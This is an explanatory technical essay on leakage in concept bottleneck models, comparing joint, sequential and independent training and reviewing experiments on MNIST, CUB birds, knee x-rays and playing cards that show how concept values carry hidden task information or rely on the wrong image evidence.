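The joint model with two units reached an AUC of 0.999. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" example above a randomly chosen "no" example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network that received the true labels for x and y reached only 0.875, with an accuracy of 75%, as expected without access to z. The values of x and y settle the answer for half the examples, and the network has to guess on the rest, which gives 75% accuracy. It ranks every pair correctly except the quarter in which neither example is settled, and it gets half of those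 right by chance, so its AUC is 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. (Mahinpei and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling at about 83%, which seems to be a slip.) The joint model with two units exceeded 90% accuracy at every λ they tried up to 0.1, so its two values must have contained information about z.

Mahinpei and colleagues measured how well each unit's value ranks the examples by each concept, in order to locate the information. The table gives the AUCs for the two labelled units at λ = 0.1.

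| Units in the concept layer | Own concept | The other labelled concept of the pair | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y and z labelled | above 0.999 | 0.65 | 0.64 and 0.66 |
| x and y labelled | 0.97 and 0.98 | 0.64 and 0.66 | 0.75 and 0.74 |
| x and y labelled, one free | above 0.999 | 0.59 and 0.60 | 0.68 and 0.69 |

An AUC of 0.75 for z is the highest possible for a unit that also ranks its own concept perfectly. AUC compares pairs of examples, one with z positive and one with z negative. In half of these pairs, x has the same sign in both examples, and the x unit can rank them all correctly by z. In the other half, x differs, and the unit must rank the example with positive x higher, which gives the right order for z only half the time. The maximum AUC is therefore 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The wing value in the invented example, with levels of 0.99, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.01, would score exactly this.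 The two labelled units thus contained almost as much information about z as their own labels allowed. Both AUCs are also above 0.5, so the values tended to be higher when z was positive, which is the direction in which the gradient of the task loss pushes them.

The encoding made the labelled units slightly worse at ranking their own concepts. Without a place for z, they scored 0.97 and 0.98 instead of above 0.999.

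Even with all three concepts labelled, each unit carried some information about the other two (AUCs of about 0.65). One possible reason is that, although a complete set of labels removes the need for a code, the task loss still pulls every value toward the answer, and a "yes" answer makes each of the three concepts more likely. Another is that some features depend on more than one of the original numbers. Mahinpei and colleagues trained all the models in this experiment jointly, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the schedule from that of the features.

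Adding the free unit removed only some of the information about z from the labelled units. Their AUCs for z fell from about 0.75 to about 0.69, still slightly above the level in the fully labelled model. The free unit's own AUC for z averaged 0.4 across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that it did not consistently align with the missing concept. The average probably understates how much information about z the unit carried. An unlabelled unit can either rise or fall with z, and an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, so a spread this wide suggests that some runs ended near each extreme. In some runs, however, the free unit also carried information about x and y, so it did not represent z alone.

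Leakage also had a practical limit in this experiment. Mahinpei and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.001 to 10 and found that 0.1 generally gave the best balance between concept accuracy and task accuracy. At high values, the model became much less accurate than an ordinary network, although a faint enough code would still have lowered its total loss. The model's second stage had only five units and trained for 350 passes over the data, which may not have been enough to learn to use such a faint code.

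### One concept at a time on knee x-rays

Removing labels has a similar effect on real data. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) went back to the Osteoarthritis Initiative x-rays and trained models that each had one of the ten radiological features as their only concept. A single feature, such as a bone spur at one place in the joint, should be a poor guide to the overall grade. They compared each model with an oracle that predicts the grade from that feature's true value. The table gives root mean squared errors on the 0-to-3 scale, each averaged over five runs.

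| Training | Best single concept | Worst single concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The bottleneck barely constrained the joint models. With the tenth concept alone, the joint model's error was 0.44 and the oracle's was 0.80, while the joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42. The choice of concept also made little difference to the joint models, whose errors differed by 0.06 between the best and worst concepts, compared with 0.21 for the oracle. Each joint model seems to have turned its one labelled value into something close to a severity grade, regardless of which concept the value was supposed to represent.

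Most of the joint models' advantage must come from letting the task loss reach the first stage, because the sequential models had the same x-rays and labels, yet their error on one of the ten concepts was 0.75, compared with the joint model's 0.44. A predicted concept can outperform a noisy label without the task loss, and the sequential models had slightly lower errors than the oracle on the other nine concepts.

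The design exaggerates what happens in an ordinary concept model. Margeloiu and colleagues kept λ at 1, the value that Koh and colleagues had used for ten concepts. With one concept, the step loss has one term instead of ten, and the task loss acts entirely on a single value. In Koh and colleagues' own comparison, which used all ten concepts, the task loss did not improve accuracy by reshaping the steps. The oracle's error of 0.16 suggests that the ten true concepts nearly determine the grade, and that most of the remaining error came from misjudging the x-rays. A code in the steps cannot supply information that the first stage failed to extract.

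### Noisy labels on birds

The original annotations of the CUB photographs, which were not combined by voting, leave much more of the answer undetermined. Annotators often marked an attribute as not visible. Hoagy Cunningham ran the experiment on these labels and posted it on 5 April 2023 as *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck*. The models predict 109 attributes in 28 categories, such as beak shape, using a small two-layer network for each attribute on top of a shared, pretrained image network. The table gives the approximate test accuracies.

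| Training | With predicted concepts | With every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 70% | 15% |
| Sequential | 40% | 30% |
| Independent | near 0% | 50% |

The joint and sequential models differ only in whether the task loss reaches the first stage, and this made a 30-percentage-point difference on predicted concepts. The independent models' second stage did best of the three on true labels, but it had fitted the training labels so closely that it was almost useless on predicted ones.

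Cunningham expected the extra information to be stored in the concepts with the most unused capacity. A concept that is almost always absent, such as a rare beak shape, has low entropy, so its label usually gives the second stage very little information. Cunningham compared each concept's entropy with the average difference between the values that joint and sequential models gave it. Across several joint models, the differences were larger for concepts with lower entropy. Rare concepts should be easier to estimate, which alone would make the models agree more on them, so the larger differences suggest that extra information moved into those concepts. However, the strength of the correlation varied a lot between models, and a difference between two predictions is only indirect evidence of hidden information.

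The pattern may arise because the step loss penalizes changes to rare concepts less when the first stage passes on raw scores. Moving a score up or down by a small amount ε adds about p(1 − p)ε²/2 nats to the step loss, where p is the honest probability of the concept. A shift of 1 adds about 0.12 nats when the concept is present half the time but only about 0.01 when it is present 2% of the time. The second stage receives the same shift in both cases, so a rare concept can carry the same signal with about a twelfth of the added loss. For a shift of fixed size in the probability itself, the added loss is larger for a rare concept.

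*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* found a related pattern in joint models that take more than one kind of input. Concepts that the models detected poorly had significantly more task leakage than those they detected moderately or very well. Concepts with more task leakage also tended to share more unintended information with other concepts. Poorly detected concepts are not necessarily rare, so this doesn't confirm the finding on birds. It is also unclear whether concepts that are hard to predict leave more room for other information, or whether the other information makes them harder to predict.

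### How similar the codes were

Cunningham planned to remove the hidden information by "crossing the wires" between two jointly trained models, so that half the time each second stage received concepts from the other model's first stage. The plan depended on separately trained models hiding information in different ways, as the toy autoencoders had. On the bird data, crossing the wires barely changed the loss or accuracy curves, because the two models had started from the same pretrained network and had already learned to hide information in nearly the same way.

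The similarity persisted under some changes in training. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to one of the two models made the swapped pairs less accurate, but they still did far better than a sequential model. Changing the concept weight λ had a larger effect. The more two models differed in λ, the worse one's second stage worked with the other's concepts, and accuracy was low when the weights were far apart.

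A second stage could use some of the extra information without having been trained with the first stage that produced it. On the training images, a second stage from sequential training was more accurate with concepts from joint models than with those from the first stage it had learned from. This fits the gradient argument, because the task loss can improve the answer by moving concepts in directions to which the second stage already responds. For example, it might raise "spotted wing" for every bird of a species that usually has spotted wings, whatever the annotator marked for that photograph. Such a value counts as leakage because it contains information about the species that the label lacks, but it may also describe the bird better than the label does. The accuracies in the table can't separate this kind of leakage from an arbitrary code, but they suggest that freezing the second stage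 would not keep hidden information out if the first stage could still learn from the task loss.

Pairs of models with crossed connections did no better than single joint models at combining test accuracy with accuracy under correction, even when the paired models had very different concept weights and their codes differed. Cunningham found a likely explanation by training a small classifier to identify which of two first stages had produced a given set of concepts. It was right 82% to 98% of the time in the four pairs tested, including pairs with identical settings. A second stage that receives concepts from two sources can therefore distinguish the sources and learn a separate response to each, instead of relying on what they have in common.

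### Four conditions that increase leakage

Parisini and colleagues varied the training conditions one at a time and identified four causes of leakage: missing concepts, a second stage that is too simple, an encoding that can hold more information than the concepts require, and a low weight on the concept loss. One of their datasets builds on Mahinpei and colleagues' majority task.

When the labels leave out concepts the task depends on, a model can lower its task loss by encoding the missing information in the intermediate steps. In the majority example, leaking can lower the loss by 0.347 nats, which is exactly the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the two labels are known. Verghese and colleagues likewise expect leakage mainly where the labels do not fully describe the task.

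A second stage that is too simple can make a code worthwhile even when no labels are missing. If the answer is "yes" when a bird has exactly one of two features, each present independently in half of all birds, a linear second stage with honest inputs can only guess, at a loss of ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The first stage can do the missing work by adjusting its raw scores, where a positive score means "present" and a negative one "absent":

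| Features present | Scores | Sum | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 and 3 | 6 | No |
| One | 10 and −3 | 7 | Yes |
| Neither | −10 and −10 | −20 | No |

Every score has the right sign, and the second stage only has to check whether the sum exceeds 6.5. The less confident scores add about 0.05 nats to the step loss, so this code lowers the total loss for any λ up to about 14. Choosing a linear second stage for its interpretability may therefore make the concepts harder to interpret.

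An over-expressive encoding reduces how much leakage raises the step loss. Some concept models represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. The step loss then constrains only the part of the vector that determines the concept's probability. In the majority example, the model could encode the tail in another part of the wing's vector without changing the wing's probability. This would add nothing to the step loss, so no value of λ could discourage it.

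A low concept weight λ reduces the penalty on the code more directly, because λ multiplies whatever the code adds to the step loss. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage never reached zero as λ rose, and that it sometimes increased again at high values. Fainter codes could explain some of the leakage that remained, but not the increase. Some leakage may also come from a source other than the task loss. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training, and Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage in sequentially trained models too, where the first stage had learned only from the step labels.

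## Does training the first stage without the task prevent leakage?

In sequential training, the first stage never receives the task loss. Margeloiu and colleagues write that this stage therefore has "no incentive to learn the targets", which is how they explain why their sequential models performed about as well as an oracle on single knee features. Some papers treat sequential training as a guarantee, such as *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), which states that it "ensures concepts remain faithful to their annotations". *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* says only that it mitigates leakage.

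The point about incentives is correct, but it doesn't follow that the steps are honest. A first stage can pass on information it wasn't trained to pass on, and a second stage that learns from its outputs can use that information.

### Fours and fives in data that contain neither

Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The task was to predict whether a digit was odd or even, and the only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They used a subset with equal numbers of odd and even digits but no fours or fives, in either training or testing, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every image. A classifier given only these labels has to guess, which yields 50% accuracy.

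The first stage, a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, output a probability for each concept. Mahinpei and colleagues trained it on the concept labels and froze it, then trained a second network of the same design to predict odd or even from the two probabilities. The second network was right on 69% of the test images.

Because the labels never vary, any information the two probabilities carry about the answer is leakage. An accuracy of 69% on evenly split classes requires at least 0.11 of the one bit of information needed for perfect accuracy.

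Mahinpei and colleagues traced the source of the leakage with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of images varies most. Each image's position along the top direction correlated with its "is a 4" value (−0.72) and its "is a 5" value (−0.67). A classifier given only this position told odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy. The two concept values therefore approximately encoded a measurement that happens to separate odd digits from even ones.

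Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) replicated the result in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeating the experiment ten times with a smaller first stage and with three and four as the missing digits. Their second stage found the three training images with the most similar concept values and took a majority vote on the answer. Its accuracy was 67.3% with soft values and 50.5% when they rounded the values to yes or no. They also ran a version with all ten digits present. Without leakage, the two concepts should determine the answer for a fifth of the images and leave the rest to guessing, for an accuracy of about 60%. Rounded values gave 59.6% and soft values 64.2%, so leakage also occurs when the concepts appear in the data, although it added less accuracy here.

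### What a confidence value reveals about the input

The simplest first stage computes a raw score from the input x and converts it into a probability:

s = w · x + b

ĉ = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The score s is proportional to the input's distance from the decision boundary, where s = 0 and the probability is 0.5, and it is positive on one side and negative on the other. A soft concept therefore gives the input's position along one direction, whereas the label gives only its side of the boundary.

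Lockhart and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters of points in a plane. The table gives the height of each cluster's centre and the soft value that results if the first stage uses height as its raw score.

| Height of centre | Concept | Answer | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | No | No | 0.12 |
| −1 | No | Yes | 0.27 |
| 1 | Yes | No | 0.73 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.88 |

Every soft value rounds to the correct label. The label doesn't help predict the answer, because each concept value goes with "yes" and "no" equally often. But the four soft values differ, so a second stage can learn which answer belongs to each. In the experiment, the second stage reached 49.5% accuracy with rounded values and 85.6% with soft values. In another version, every point had the concept label "no", as in the MNIST experiment, and soft values gave 98.1% accuracy.

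A first stage with hidden layers draws a curved boundary, but its confidence still varies with the input on each side. In an appendix, Mahinpei and colleagues built a case with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts. The true concept labels predicted the answer with 74.5% accuracy. The first stage identified the right concept for only 87.0% of the test points, yet a second stage trained on its outputs predicted the answer with 95.9% accuracy, close to the 99.3% of a network that used the features directly. The three outputs had two independent dimensions, the same number as the input, so the bottleneck was no narrower than the data. A plot of the outputs showed the original arrangement of the points mostly intact.

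The amount of leakage also depended on a design choice unrelated to the concepts. Replacing the linear outputs with sigmoid ones, which map every value to between 0 and 1, lowered the accuracy from 95.9% to 89.5%. Mahinpei and colleagues warn against treating such an accuracy as evidence of how well the real-world concepts predict the outcome. A model's "increased tremors" value may predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors themselves are a poor predictor.

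### Whether better training of the first stage would help

If the input fully determines every label, a perfect first stage outputs exactly 0 or 1 and leaks nothing. In the MNIST experiment, it would output 0 for every image. Mahinpei and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their case when they write that soft values "necessarily" encode how the data are distributed. Real networks only come close to 0 or 1, though, and the small differences that remain depend on the image.

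Even a perfect first stage can leak when the labels are uncertain. Suppose annotators call the belly "red" for 90% of the birds of one species and 60% of the birds of another, whose bellies are closer to brown. A perfect first stage would predict 0.9 and 0.6, and a second stage can tell the species apart from these values far more reliably than from any single annotator's label. More training data would not remove the leak, because it would only make the two values more exact.

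Lockhart and colleagues regard this kind of doubt as legitimate information and tried to keep it while removing the rest. They ran the first stage repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off, rounded each output to yes or no, and averaged the votes. The votes tend to agree when an input is far from the boundary, so the average no longer shows how far away the input is. On MNIST, accuracy fell to chance (50.2%). On an artificial dataset where doubt about the concept indicates the answer, accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 51.9% for ordinary rounding. The leakage formula would still count what the second stage learned from this doubt as leakage, because the true labels don't contain that doubt.

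Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, instead attribute leakage to a shift between the data on which the first stage learned its concepts and the data on which it is later used. In their version of the MNIST experiment, they trained the first stage only on fours and fives and tested on all the other digits. A linear second stage was right about 64% of the time. They also trained a first stage on pictures of simple shapes, with labels for shape, size and rotation, while keeping position almost constant. In the test pictures, position varied and alone determined the answer. Accuracy was about 90%, although none of the labels described position.

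Their remedy is to detect unfamiliar inputs and answer those at random, which lowered accuracy on the digits to about 51%. This may be sensible for a model that meets digits it has never seen, but leakage can also occur without a shift in the data. Mahinpei and colleagues' two-feature model leaked on test points of the same kind as its training points, and so did the models in Lockhart and colleagues' four-cluster experiment.

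### Random concepts

If leakage comes from the geometry of the data, even meaningless concepts should produce it. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with 500 images each of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 in both the training and the test set. For each concept, they drew a random weight between 0 and 1 for every pixel, added up the weighted pixels, and labelled an image "true" if the sum fell below a random threshold. They trained the models sequentially to predict whether each digit was odd or even, and averaged the accuracy over ten runs.

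| Number of random concepts | True yes/no labels | Soft predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that saw the pixels directly reached 99%. With 100 concepts, the soft values let most of the useful information through. The gap between soft predictions and true labels, a rough sign of leakage, grew from 3 to 14 percentage points.

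Linear algebra suggests this, because if the inputs have d dimensions and the first stage passes on d raw scores that measure independent directions, a second stage can solve for the input exactly. Adding concepts brings a model closer to that point, whatever the concepts mean. *VLG-CBM* (2024) cites a related finding that randomly selected concepts can approach the accuracy of a carefully chosen set as their number grows. It concludes that accuracy alone is a poor measure of what a concept layer has learned.

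The column of true labels is more surprising, since a yes or no has no decimals that could carry extra information. But the concepts are less random than they sound. All the pixel weights are positive, so each concept roughly indicates whether the image contains less than a certain amount of ink. Zeros and sixes usually take more ink than ones and sevens, so the amount of ink is a fair guide to whether a digit in this subset is odd or even.

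One such concept shows only whether the amount of ink is above or below a threshold, but a hundred with different thresholds together give the amount quite precisely. Rounding removes the decimals from each value, but the pattern of yeses and noes across the values can hold the same information. This is why Mahinpei and colleagues doubt that hard concepts are a complete solution, although rounding worked for Lockhart and colleagues, who had only two concepts.

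The true labels leak nothing by the definition used here, because a label cannot contain more information than itself. They describe the image accurately and happen to reveal the answer in combination. Rounded predictions can leak, because they include the first stage's mistakes. If the first stage labels brown wings as black mainly in one species, those mistakes are evidence of the species, which is leakage even though every value is only a yes or no.

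### Accidental and optimised leakage

In these experiments, the information ended up in the steps by accident. The first stage computed its concepts in a way that preserved other facts about the input, and the second stage learned to use them. In joint training, the task loss changes the first stage so that its outputs reveal more about the answer. The leakage formula can return the same number in both cases because it measures only how much information the steps contain.

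Accidental leakage depends on whether the answer happens to vary along the directions that the concept values measure. On MNIST, the answer varied along them to some extent, and the second stage reached 69%. Optimised leakage does not depend on this, because training can turn those directions toward the answer. In Mahinpei and colleagues' majority task, two jointly trained values were enough to rank the examples almost perfectly, even though the third concept was independent of both labels.

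This explains why the sequential models of Margeloiu and colleagues stayed near the oracle. A value trained to detect a bone spur in one part of the knee varies mostly with that bone spur, and any other information it carries may add little about the overall grade. The oracle was also harder to beat than on MNIST, where the labels were useless for the task and any leakage would lift the model above chance. The x-ray models did show a small effect. With the same first stage, the sequential model had a lower error than the independent one for each of the ten features, by 0.01 to 0.08 on the 0-to-3 scale. This improvement must have come from training the second stage on predictions, though the second stage may partly have learned to compensate for the first stage's errors rather than to use leaked information.

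Havasi and colleagues made a similar comparison on hospital records from the MIMIC-III database. Their models predict a warning score from 0 to 15 using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". Independent training gave 45.9% accuracy, sequential training 47.6%, and joint training 48.0%. On the CUB bird photographs, the figures were 72.8%, 73.9% and, for the best joint model, 82.7%. The gain from independent to sequential training is a rough upper limit on how much accidental leakage helped the second stage, and it is under two points on both datasets. On the birds, most of the joint model's advantage appeared only when the task loss was also used to train the first stage.

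A small gain in accuracy does not mean that the second stage uses the concepts as intended. Havasi and colleagues found that correcting concepts soon made their sequential models less accurate on both datasets, while their independent models improved. They attribute the drop to leakage, but it may also have occurred because the corrected values were unlike the sequential models' training inputs. Margeloiu and colleagues compared how much each concept influenced the answer in different CUB models. The pattern in the sequential models agreed only moderately with the oracle's (R² of 0.47), and the joint models' pattern agreed less (0.24).

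### What freezing a stage prevents

Freezing the first stage stops the task loss from adding information to the steps, but it does not remove information they already contain. If engineers train a new second stage for another task on the same frozen first stage, the same step values may leak different information, because the new second stage will use whatever improves its answers.

Freezing the second stage and retraining the first on the task is much weaker protection. The frozen stage still passes the gradient of the task loss back to the concepts, as in joint training. In the invented example from the previous section, a bird belongs to the species if it has at least two of three features, and only the wing and the beak have labels. Suppose the second stage has learned from honest values of 0.99 and 0.01, and now computes the probability of "yes" from the raw score

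10 × (wing + beak − 1)

For a bird with a red wing and a straight beak, the score is 0 and the probability is 0.5. Suppose we then freeze this stage and retrain the first using the task loss. If the tail is plain, the correct answer is "no", and the first stage can raise the probability of "no" to 0.71 by lowering the wing value from 0.99 to 0.90. If the tail is striped, it can raise the probability of "yes" to 0.71 by raising the beak value from 0.01 to 0.10. Either change reduces the task loss by 0.35 nats and increases the step loss by 0.095, so it lowers the total loss for any λ below about 3.7.

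Freezing the second stage does limit how faint the code can be. A jointly trained second stage can learn to magnify a tiny difference, but the frozen one keeps its multiplier of 10. A shift of 0.001 would reduce the task loss by only 0.005 nats, which puts little pressure on the first stage to make it. The first stage must also move its values in directions the frozen stage already responds to.

Those directions may be enough to carry a lot of information, since the sequentially trained second stage in the unvoted CUB experiment did better with concepts from joint models than with concepts from its own first stage. The comparison used training images, and the joint models may have memorised the species in some of them, so it probably overstates the gain on new photographs. The experiment also didn't include retraining a first stage against the frozen second stage, but the result makes it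 likely that such retraining would succeed.

The same reasoning applies to schedules that begin with sequential training and end with joint training. After the sequential phase, the concepts contain only accidental leakage, but the second stage already uses it. The task loss in the joint phase can then strengthen that leakage. The joint phase minimizes the same weighted sum of losses as ordinary joint training, so starting sequentially does not change which solutions have the lowest loss. It can help only if the joint phase is too short, or its learning rate too low, for the first stage to change much.

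Freezing the first stage only after joint training would preserve any code it had learned. To remove the code, engineers would have to retrain the first stage on the concept labels alone and then fit a new second stage. Even this might leave traces of the faintest codes, because they barely raise the step loss and so give training little to correct.

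## What does independent training guarantee, and what does it cost?

An independently trained second stage learns only from true labels. It never receives a predicted step during training, so no gradient can teach it to read a code in the decimals. On the inputs it learns from, every standard leakage score is zero by construction, because those scores compare the values that the second stage receives with the true labels, and here the two are identical. In the conditional formula, replacing ĉ with c gives

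H(Y | c) − H(Y | c, c) = 0

The guarantee covers only what the second stage learns. Independent and sequential training fit the first stage in the same way, so any score computed from the predicted steps alone is the same for both. In the MNIST experiment with no fours or fives, a sequentially trained second stage learned to tell odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy. An independently trained one would have received two zeros for every training image, so it could have learned nothing about odd and even from them, and its accuracy would have been no better than chance on average.

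### From true labels to predictions

Passing hard values gives the second stage test inputs in the same form as its training inputs, so it processes a predicted "yes" exactly as it learned to process a true one. The first stage's mistakes can still be informative, so a score computed on rounded predictions can be above zero, but the second stage hasn't learned to use the pattern of mistakes.

The guarantee is weaker with soft values because training on labels determines the second stage's output only for inputs of 0 and 1. A second stage that switches from "no" to "yes" at 0.2 fits the labels as well as one that switches at 0.8, but the two give different answers for 0.7. In the MNIST case, the two concept inputs are always zero during training, so their weights would receive no gradient and would keep their random starting values. The answer would then vary arbitrarily with the soft values.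 The second stage can therefore respond to hidden information in soft values, even though it has not learned to.

Havasi and colleagues avoid in-between inputs without simply rounding. Their hard models draw 200 sets of yes-or-no concepts from the predicted probabilities, run the second stage on each set, and average the answers. With a single concept of probability p, the average approaches

p × f(1) + (1 − p) × f(0)

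Changing p by 0.02 changes the probability of the answer by at most 0.02. The jointly trained second stage in the majority example could multiply that change by 300.

On the CUB birds, these hard models reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 72.8% for independent models that passed soft values. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of hard values, because the hard models also had a larger second stage and trained for 150 passes over the data instead of 60. They also got all 112 concepts right for 68% of the test birds, compared with 48% for the soft independent models. On the hospital records, the hard models scored 46.6%, between the soft independent models and the sequential ones. Passing only hard values therefore need not reduce accuracy much when the concept set is complete, as it is in both datasets.

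Independent training hurts performance more when labels are missing. Choosing hard or soft values can't fix this, because the second stage has learned to predict the answer only from the remaining labels. Noisy labels can also make the mismatch far worse. In *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck*, for example, they left the independent models almost useless on predicted concepts.

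### An unreliable concept and a reliable one

An invented example with two concepts isolates another drawback of independent training. The answer always equals concept A. Concept B agrees with A 95% of the time, and each concept is present in half of all cases. The first stage gets A right 70% of the time and B right 99% of the time, and its errors on the two are independent.

The independent second stage is trained on true labels, in which A is always right and B is sometimes wrong, so it learns to rely on A and ignore B. At test time it receives predictions of A that are wrong in 30% of cases, so it scores 70%.

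The sequential second stage sees the predictions. The predicted B matches the answer when B agrees with A and the prediction is right, or when both fail:

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941

The predicted A matches the correct answer only 70% of the time. When the predicted A and B disagree, the second stage should assign an 87% probability to the answer B indicates, so it follows B and is correct about 94% of the time.

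| Concepts corrected | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 94.1% |
| A only | 100% | 94.1% |
| B only | 70% | 95% |
| Both | 100% | 95% |

Correcting A makes the independent model perfect but doesn't improve the sequential one, which has learned that reports of A are unreliable and receives no signal that this one came from an expert. Using soft values doesn't help much. Suppose the first stage outputs 0.7 or 0.3 for A and 0.99 or 0.01 for B, and the second stage is linear. Setting A to 1 moves it 2.5 times as far from the midpoint as 0.7 did, but B still contributes more to the prediction, with 2.8 in log-odds against 2.1 for A.

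Neither model leaks. The true labels determine the answer completely, and the predicted B contains slightly less information about the answer than the true B does. With both concepts corrected, the sequential model's accuracy is still five points below what the true concepts allow, so a shortfall like this does not prove leakage. A drop below the model's uncorrected accuracy would be stronger evidence, but no such drop occurs here.

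Which model is better depends on how often someone will check A. If a user corrects A in a fraction q of cases, the independent model scores 70 + 30q percent, which exceeds 94.1% only when q is above about 80%. Koh and colleagues found a smaller version of the same trade-off in the knee x-rays.

The 70% figure assumes that the first stage judges A only from A's own evidence in the input, but the step loss doesn't require this. A first stage that could use the whole input would score better on A by looking for B, since that alone is right 94% of the time. The independent model would then also score 94% uncorrected and still reach 100% once a user corrected A. But the value labelled "A" would actually report B. In the 5% of cases where A and B differ, it would be wrong 99% of the time, and those may be the cases where a user most wants to know about A.

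### Where the models look

No training schedule guarantees that the first stage detects a concept from the right evidence. Independent and sequential training can't differ here, because they produce the same first stage. Joint training could differ, but the studies that compare all three schedules on birds find that the first stage can use the wrong evidence under each of them.

Margeloiu and colleagues examined the question with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced an output. They compared joint and independent models on CUB training images for which both had predicted the concept correctly. For "wing pattern", both models drew on the entire bird. For "leg colour", none of the three methods used to compute the maps highlighted the leg. The study suggests that independent training may be the only schedule that makes concept models interpretable, predictive and correctable,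 but its own maps are evidence against interpretability.

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues repeated the test with an independent model, a sequential model and two joint ones. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output among the units of each earlier layer in turn, back to the pixels. Under every schedule, relevance spread over most of the bird, and the eyes were often among the most influential features, even for concepts unrelated to eyes. In the independent model, which got 96.9% of concept values right, the most relevant pixel was on average about 100 pixels from the body part the concept described, in images 299 pixels wide.

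Saliency maps are imperfect evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept models. Integrated gradients, the main method in their study, put the most relevant pixel about a third further from the right body part than relevance propagation did on the same independently trained model. Hiding part of the image is a more direct test.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, blacked out either the part of the image that a concept describes or a part that belongs to an unrelated concept. They used CUB, COCO photographs of everyday scenes (where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons), and artificial pictures in which each position independently holds a triangle or a square. The table gives the average change in a concept's predicted value, on a scale from 0 to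 1.

| Images | Concept's own part hidden | Unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| COCO scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Artificial shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |

Hiding any one part of a bird hardly changed the model's predictions. The model could still predict the colour of a tail that was no longer visible. Small changes are partly to be expected, since most attributes are absent from most birds, and hiding a part may leave a "no" as it was. But the result held for tail attributes alone, counting only those the model had predicted with at least 75% confidence.

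The model behaved properly on the artificial shapes. Hiding a shape moved its concept's value by 0.5, about what one would expect if the model's predictions were then no better than chance. Even there, pixel changes elsewhere in the picture, chosen to do the most damage, could move a concept's value across its full range. Natural images contain nothing like these changes, so this result is weaker evidence about ordinary use than the masking results are.

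Wrong evidence and leakage are separate faults, although they can occur together. A tail-colour value read from the chest may match its label perfectly and give the second stage no information beyond tail colour. Raman and colleagues found that the impurity scores, which measure how well one concept's value predicts another concept, did not distinguish models that were more sensitive to irrelevant pixels from less sensitive ones.

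### Labels that belong to the species

The usual CUB labels depend only on the species, which encourages the first stage to use the whole bird when predicting each attribute. A network that recognises a crow by its beak can predict black wings and black legs without examining either. The independent second stage then works out the species from the predicted attributes. Each step matches its label, and the second stage uses it as labelled, but the model only appears to identify the crow from its black wings, when in fact it predicted black wings because it had already recognised a crow.

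For some photographs, the network can match every label only by recognising the species. Furby and colleagues point out that male and female mallards share one set of labels despite looking quite different, so for at least one sex, some labels must contradict what the picture shows. The network also has to rely on the species when a labelled tail is outside the frame or behind a branch. Koh and colleagues acknowledge these exceptions, along with differences between young and adult birds, but consider the labels mostly accurate.

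Correlations between concepts can cause the same problem even if every label is accurate. Raman and colleagues derive a bound for a predictor that uses only other concepts, which it knows perfectly:

error ≤ α + (1 − β)^s

Here s is the number of useful clues among the other concepts. Each clue is present in at least a share β of images and, when present, is wrong at most a share α of the time. The last term is the chance that no clue is present, if the clues occur independently. With ten clues that each appear in 30% of images and are wrong 5% of the time when present, a model could predict the concept with an error of at most 8% without looking at the concept itself. A large set of bird attributes contains many such clues.

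### Playing cards and chest x-rays

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested whether better labels would lead models to predict concepts from the relevant parts of an image. They generated pictures of three playing cards, used the identity of each card as a concept, and trained models to predict the rank of the poker hand. In two versions of the data, the cards came from a full deck of 52 and appeared in many combinations. In a third, every hand of the same rank contained the same three cards, so the rank alone determined the concept labels, as in CUB. The labels were accurate in all three versions, and the models predicted more than 99.9% of concept values correctly.

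With varied combinations, models trained independently or sequentially mostly placed between 70% and 80% of a concept's positive relevance on the right card. An even spread over the three cards would give 33%, and a network trained without concept labels came close to that, at 30% to 40%. With fixed combinations, little of the positive relevance for most concepts fell on the right card. The two and the four of hearts, for example, appeared only in the straight flush and always together, so the network could not learn from the labels which was which. The four of clubs appeared in two hands, alongside different cards in each, and the network learned to locate it.

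CUB has both wrong labels and fixed combinations, so either could have caused the wrong evidence. In this experiment, fixed combinations were enough to produce wrong evidence without wrong labels. But the fixed version also used only 11 cards instead of 52, so the combinations weren't the only difference between the two versions.

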